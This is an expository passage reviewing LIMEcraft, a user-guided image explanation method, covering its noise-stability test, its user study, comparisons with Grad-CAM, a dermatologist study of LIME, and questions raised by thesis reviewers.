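LIMEcraft has two practical advantages over this method. It needs only the classifier's scores, whereas Sobieski and colleagues' algorithm uses the classifier's internals to guide the repainting. LIMEcraft also lets a doctor directly test a particular change, such as a darker rim. Sobieski and colleagues ran their main experiments on ImageNet photographs, so a dermatologist would first need a generative network that can paint convincing skin to use their method.

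### Explanations as a way to question models

Editing a mole to see whether the diagnosis changes is a way to look for faults in the classifier, and Biecek has since argued for more explanation methods with this purpose. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide explainable AI into two cultures. BLUE explanations are for people who use a model or are affected by its decisions, such as patients, and concern trust, ethics and legal rights. RED explanations, which they consider under-studied, help developers and auditors explore a model and find its faults.

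They also warn against marking an explanation wrong because it differs from an expert's outline of, say, a tumour. The explanation may be accurate and the model at fault, which a developer would want to know. Similarly, if removing hair from an image changes a diagnosis, that is a reason to investigate the classifier as well as the edit.

LIMEcraft doesn't clearly belong to either culture. Hryniewska and colleagues promote it as a tool for people who cannot program, while Biecek and Samek write that even LIME may be very difficult to understand without some technical knowledge. The table of probabilities is easier to read than a map of weights, but interpreting it takes a dermatologist to judge whether a change should matter and someone who knows the training data to judge whether the edited picture is a fair test.

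Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, propose levels of evaluation. At level 2, developers measure performance on held-out data that resemble the training data. At level 4, they look for cases where the model fails, without full access to its internals. Editing a region and seeing how the scores change is closer to level 4, though a handful of edits is a very small search.

In the 2025 paper, Biecek and Samek credit LIMEcraft with exposing biases that fully automatic segmentation could miss. This claim goes further than the skin-lesion experiment, which showed unstable predictions for one mole and did not establish whether the cause was bias, unnatural edits or a poor classifier.

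## Testing whether the user's involvement helps

LIMEcraft is a human-in-the-loop method, meaning that it needs a person's decisions before it can explain anything. Hryniewska and colleagues argue that the extra work is worthwhile because the person knows what the parts of the image are. K-means can detect that two patches of an X-ray have similar brightness, but a radiologist knows that one is lung and the other is chest wall. Users add this knowledge to the explanation by outlining regions on the browser page, which requires no programming.

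LIMEcraft needs someone to mark every image, unless masks already exist. Unlike LIME, it doesn't work directly on text or tables. Hryniewska and colleagues suggest two extensions but test neither. For sound, a user could divide a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, into rectangles by frequency. For tables, a user could choose the thresholds that split a numerical variable into groups.

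If the argument is right, explanations made with a person's help should be more stable, more useful to readers, and more faithful to what the classifier relies on. The paper tests stability with noisy images and collects users' opinions in a questionnaire, but it does not measure faithfulness.

### Explanations of noisy digits

According to *LIMEcraft*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that adding a little noise to an image changes LIME's explanations a lot. To see whether an outline would help, Hryniewska's team trained a very small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had one convolutional layer, which detects small patterns across the image, and one layer that turned the results into a score for each digit. It classified 98.07% of the test images correctly.

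The researchers then added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Brightness ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and they clipped values outside this range. In their illustrated example, a handwritten 7, the standard deviation σ of the noise rose from 0.2 to 0.8. LIME and LIMEcraft both used k-means, so the main difference between them was the outline around the digit.

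To compare explanations, they gave each pixel a value of 1 if its superpixel raised the score, −1 if it lowered the score and 0 if it had no significant effect. They calculated the Euclidean distance between two explanations, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The distance is 7 if a patch of 49 pixels switches from neutral to positive and nothing else changes, or 14 if the patch switches from negative to positive.

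On ten images, LIMEcraft's explanations varied less than LIME's under strong noise. The two methods performed about equally under little or no noise. Hryniewska and colleagues conclude that LIMEcraft makes explanations more repeatable.

That pattern is a poor match for their original complaint that LIME reacts to graininess a doctor would not notice. Noise with σ = 0.8 is easy to notice because it turns about 27% of black pixels brighter than mid-grey, compared with about 0.6% at σ = 0.2. LIMEcraft's advantage therefore appeared on badly degraded images, with little sign of it at the noise levels closest to the original problem.

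Some of the advantage also follows from the design. The researchers kept the outer border of the digit fixed while the noise changed, whereas LIME's borders could move anywhere. If the outline encloses 100 of the 784 pixels and the whole digit stays positive, those 100 pixels add nothing to the distance, however much noise there is.

A useful control would run k-means once on the clean image and reuse its borders for all the noisy copies. If this version of LIME were just as stable, the benefit would come from keeping the borders fixed, which doesn't require a person. There is some reason to expect this, because a plain grid of 16 rectangles produced the most consistent explanations in the experiment on scanned documents.

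An explanation can also be stable without being faithful to the classifier. A program that painted the same green square on every image would have a distance of zero at every noise level without explaining anything. Strong noise may change the classifier's prediction, or what the same prediction is based on, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The reported accuracy of 98.07% is for the ordinary test set, so it doesn't show how accurate the network was on the noisy digits.

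Hryniewska and colleagues introduce this test by citing a more serious problem. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can wrap a biased classifier so that it stays biased on real data while LIME's explanations look harmless. This works because perturbed copies look unlike real inputs, so the wrapped classifier can detect them and respond differently. Adding noise to a digit classifier that has not been wrapped does not test for this. Like LIME, LIMEcraft computes its weights from copies with hidden superpixels, so there is no obvious reason why a better outline would prevent the attack. A small edit to a real photograph might be harder for a wrapped classifier to detect, but that would need a separate experiment.

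### What 20 users thought

After a pilot, the researchers improved the tool and clarified the questionnaire. Twenty volunteers, 15 men and five women, then took part in the main user study. Eight did not know LIME, and the other 12 were split roughly equally among people who knew it poorly, moderately and well.

The participants examined Inception v3, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, with five non-medical pictures. They used LIME and LIMEcraft to judge what the model had learned and how safe it was, then filled in the questionnaire. Times varied widely, with a median of 38 minutes and an interquartile range of 34 minutes.

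Participants rated LIMEcraft higher than LIME on every question. The gap was larger for the placement of superpixel borders and for the ability to change the number of superpixels. Participants most appreciated being able to choose their own superpixels and interact with the explanation. They disagreed about whether they would like to use LIMEcraft in future and about whether editing the image made it easier to find the model's weaknesses. The second disagreement surprised Hryniewska and colleagues.

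These answers are good evidence that people liked drawing their own regions, which matters because a tool that depends on its users' effort will fail if they find the work pointless. But the largest differences were in ratings of things that LIMEcraft adds by design, such as its borders, some of which the participants had drawn themselves.

The questionnaire cannot show whether LIMEcraft helped anyone understand the classifier. The wolf-and-husky experiment in the original LIME paper came closer to testing understanding, because the researchers knew the classifier's flaw and could count how many students identified it. In a similar study, researchers could plant a flaw in a classifier, randomly assign people to use LIME or LIMEcraft, and compare how many in each group found the flaw and how long they took.

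The split over editing deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because the paper's claims about fairness depend largely on that feature. Participants with more experience of AI and LIME were also less enthusiastic about LIMEcraft's ability to reveal weaknesses. Hryniewska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study showed LIMEcraft to be a self-sufficient tool for exploring models, but favourable ratings alone cannot establish this.

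People who knew LIME better also gave lower ratings to the automatic division into superpixels and the placement of the borders. The researchers suggest that these people had already discovered LIME's weaknesses. That is plausible, but only about four participants knew LIME well, so one or two strong opinions could produce much of the pattern. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study also compared many questions with several personal characteristics, so some correlations are likely to arise by chance.

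The choice of pictures also limits the study. Almost anyone can outline a familiar object in a photograph, but the argument for LIMEcraft depends on images where finding the border takes training. The paper does not describe any of the 20 participants as doctors.

### LIMEcraft beside two kinds of heat map

Hryniewska and colleagues also compare LIMEcraft with LIME, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on three skin lesions, one with sharp borders, one with several colours and one with blurred borders. LIME's difficulties with these lesions helped motivate LIMEcraft. They criticise the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heat maps for being coarse, lacking sharp boundaries and not showing which areas lowered the score.

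Both drawbacks follow from how Grad-CAM works. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of small maps, Aᵏ, each recording where the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, αₖ, equal to the average effect that a slight increase in the map's values would have on the score for the chosen category. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

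L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The resulting map has the same resolution as that last layer. In a standard MobileNet with an input of 224 × 224 pixels, this is only 7 × 7, so each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels before the program smooths the map and stretches it over the photograph. Replacing negative values with zero removes the areas that counted against the category. A developer could keep those areas by skipping this step, but the map would still be coarse.

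The sharp edges that make LIMEcraft's pictures look more precise come from the segmentation. A green region may stop exactly at the edge of a mole because the user drew the line there. In the lesion with several colours, the user selected only the wounded part, and this choice determined which areas the explanation could distinguish. The blurred edges of a heat map at least don't imply that the exact boundary of the important area is known.

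The comparison consists of three rows of pictures without a numerical score, so it can show how the methods differ but not which is better. To test which was more faithful, the researchers could have hidden the areas each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. Hiding equal areas would keep a method from scoring better just because it highlighted more of the image.

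### Two dermatologists judge automatic explanations

Dermatologists assessed LIME, but not LIMEcraft, in a study at a hospital in São Paulo. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) took 100 images that a neural network had correctly classified as melanoma and explained each prediction with LIME and four heat-map methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and Score-CAM.

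Two dermatologists, both co-authors of the paper, graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and variety of colour. They then graded the explanations on corresponding scales without knowing which method had produced them. To grade asymmetry, for example, they divided the explanation into quarters and judged how much the quarters differed. Equal grades for lesion and explanation counted as total agreement, and grades one point apart counted as partial agreement. Finally, they saw the explanations again with the methods' names and ranked the methods by preference.

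| Method | Total or partial agreement | Rank by first dermatologist | Rank by second dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93.6% | 1 | 2 |
| LIME | 89.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 86.4% | 4 | 5 |
| Score-CAM | 84.6% | 3 | 3 |

LIME came second for agreement but near the bottom for preference. The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because only grades two points apart count as disagreement. Two grades chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2 would agree totally or partially 78% of the time, and an explanation that always received a 1 would score 100% for agreement.

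LIME did best on asymmetry, with total agreement in 57.5% of gradings. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspect this was largely a coincidence. Most melanomas are asymmetrical, and so are almost all of LIME's explanations, because LIME divides a picture into many differently coloured areas. LIME had the lowest rate of total agreement, at 14.5%, on colour, which the researchers consider probably the most relevant of the three criteria.

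The dermatologists' comments suggest why they disliked it. One wrote that LIME could outline the lesion very well but its areas were hard to interpret. The other objected that the explanations did not show why similar-looking areas of skin received different patterns. The first comment is awkward for LIMEcraft because it means a well-placed border may not be enough to satisfy a doctor. The border may also have been unusually easy to find in this study, since another network had first isolated the lesion and removed most of the background.

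LIMEcraft might do better on the second complaint. A user could keep the surrounding skin in a few large superpixels, which would leave fewer arbitrary differences between similar areas. But this would hide the differences without explaining them, and some of them might reflect real effects on the classifier.

The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the study could not test whether explanations help dermatologists notice the network's mistakes. Even so, the gap between LIME's agreement score and its ranking is a good reason to ask doctors about LIMEcraft directly.

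### When the user misses something

Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that a person who does not notice a lesion, or does not expect it to matter, will not mark it. They describe this as a risk of biasing the model, but drawing a mask does not change the classifier, so the bias enters the explanation instead.

LIMEcraft also scores the superpixels outside the mask, so the analysis still includes a lesion that the user didn't mark. The danger is that the lesion shares a superpixel with healthy tissue. In the earlier example of 30 superpixels outside the mask, each of about 1,254 pixels, a missed lesion of 400 pixels would fill about a third of one superpixel. If the user reduced the number of superpixels outside the mask to 20 to make the explanation more stable, the lesion would fill only about a fifth of one.

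Another problem is that someone who has just outlined one lesion may look mainly at the weights inside the outline and overlook a green patch elsewhere. It would be safer to begin with an automatic explanation, look for highlighted areas that nobody expected, and only then draw a mask. This wouldn't catch everything, but it could reveal something the user had missed.

### Questions from a thesis reviewer

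Michał Grochowski, an engineer at Gdańsk University of Technology, reviewed the doctoral thesis that includes LIMEcraft in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr inż. Weroniki Hryniewskiej-Guzik* (Grochowski, 2024). He recommends the thesis for a distinction and lists the LIMEcraft paper among the publications that justify it. He also asks how sensitive the method is to its starting conditions, including the randomness of k-means and the user's choice of regions.

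The noise test doesn't measure how much the scores vary with the person drawing the outline, because it kept the outline fixed. Two doctors may draw different outlines, especially around a lesion with a blurred edge. If one draws a circle with a radius of 30 pixels and the other draws one with a radius of 35, the second region is 36% larger and includes a ring of skin that may affect the score. To separate the variation due to the person from the variation due to the algorithm, several doctors would have to outline the same lesions, and the algorithm would have to be run repeatedly on each outline.

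Grochowski also asks whether having radiologists mark superpixels produces a better-trained model or "only" better explanations. The published procedure does not retrain the classifier, so any direct benefit is to the explanation. A developer who discovers that a model relies on hair could collect different training images and retrain it, but *LIMEcraft* includes no experiment that does this.

His question about end users covers all the explanation methods in the thesis. He asks whether potential users such as radiologists had checked the methods or been consulted about them, and notes that it is hard to find measures of an explanation's practical usefulness. LIMEcraft's published user study comes closest to answering this, but it used everyday pictures. The second reviewer, Jaworek-Korjakowska, writes that choosing superpixels by hand makes interpretation more controlled and reliable, but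 asks for a more detailed comparison of the thesis's methods with existing ones.
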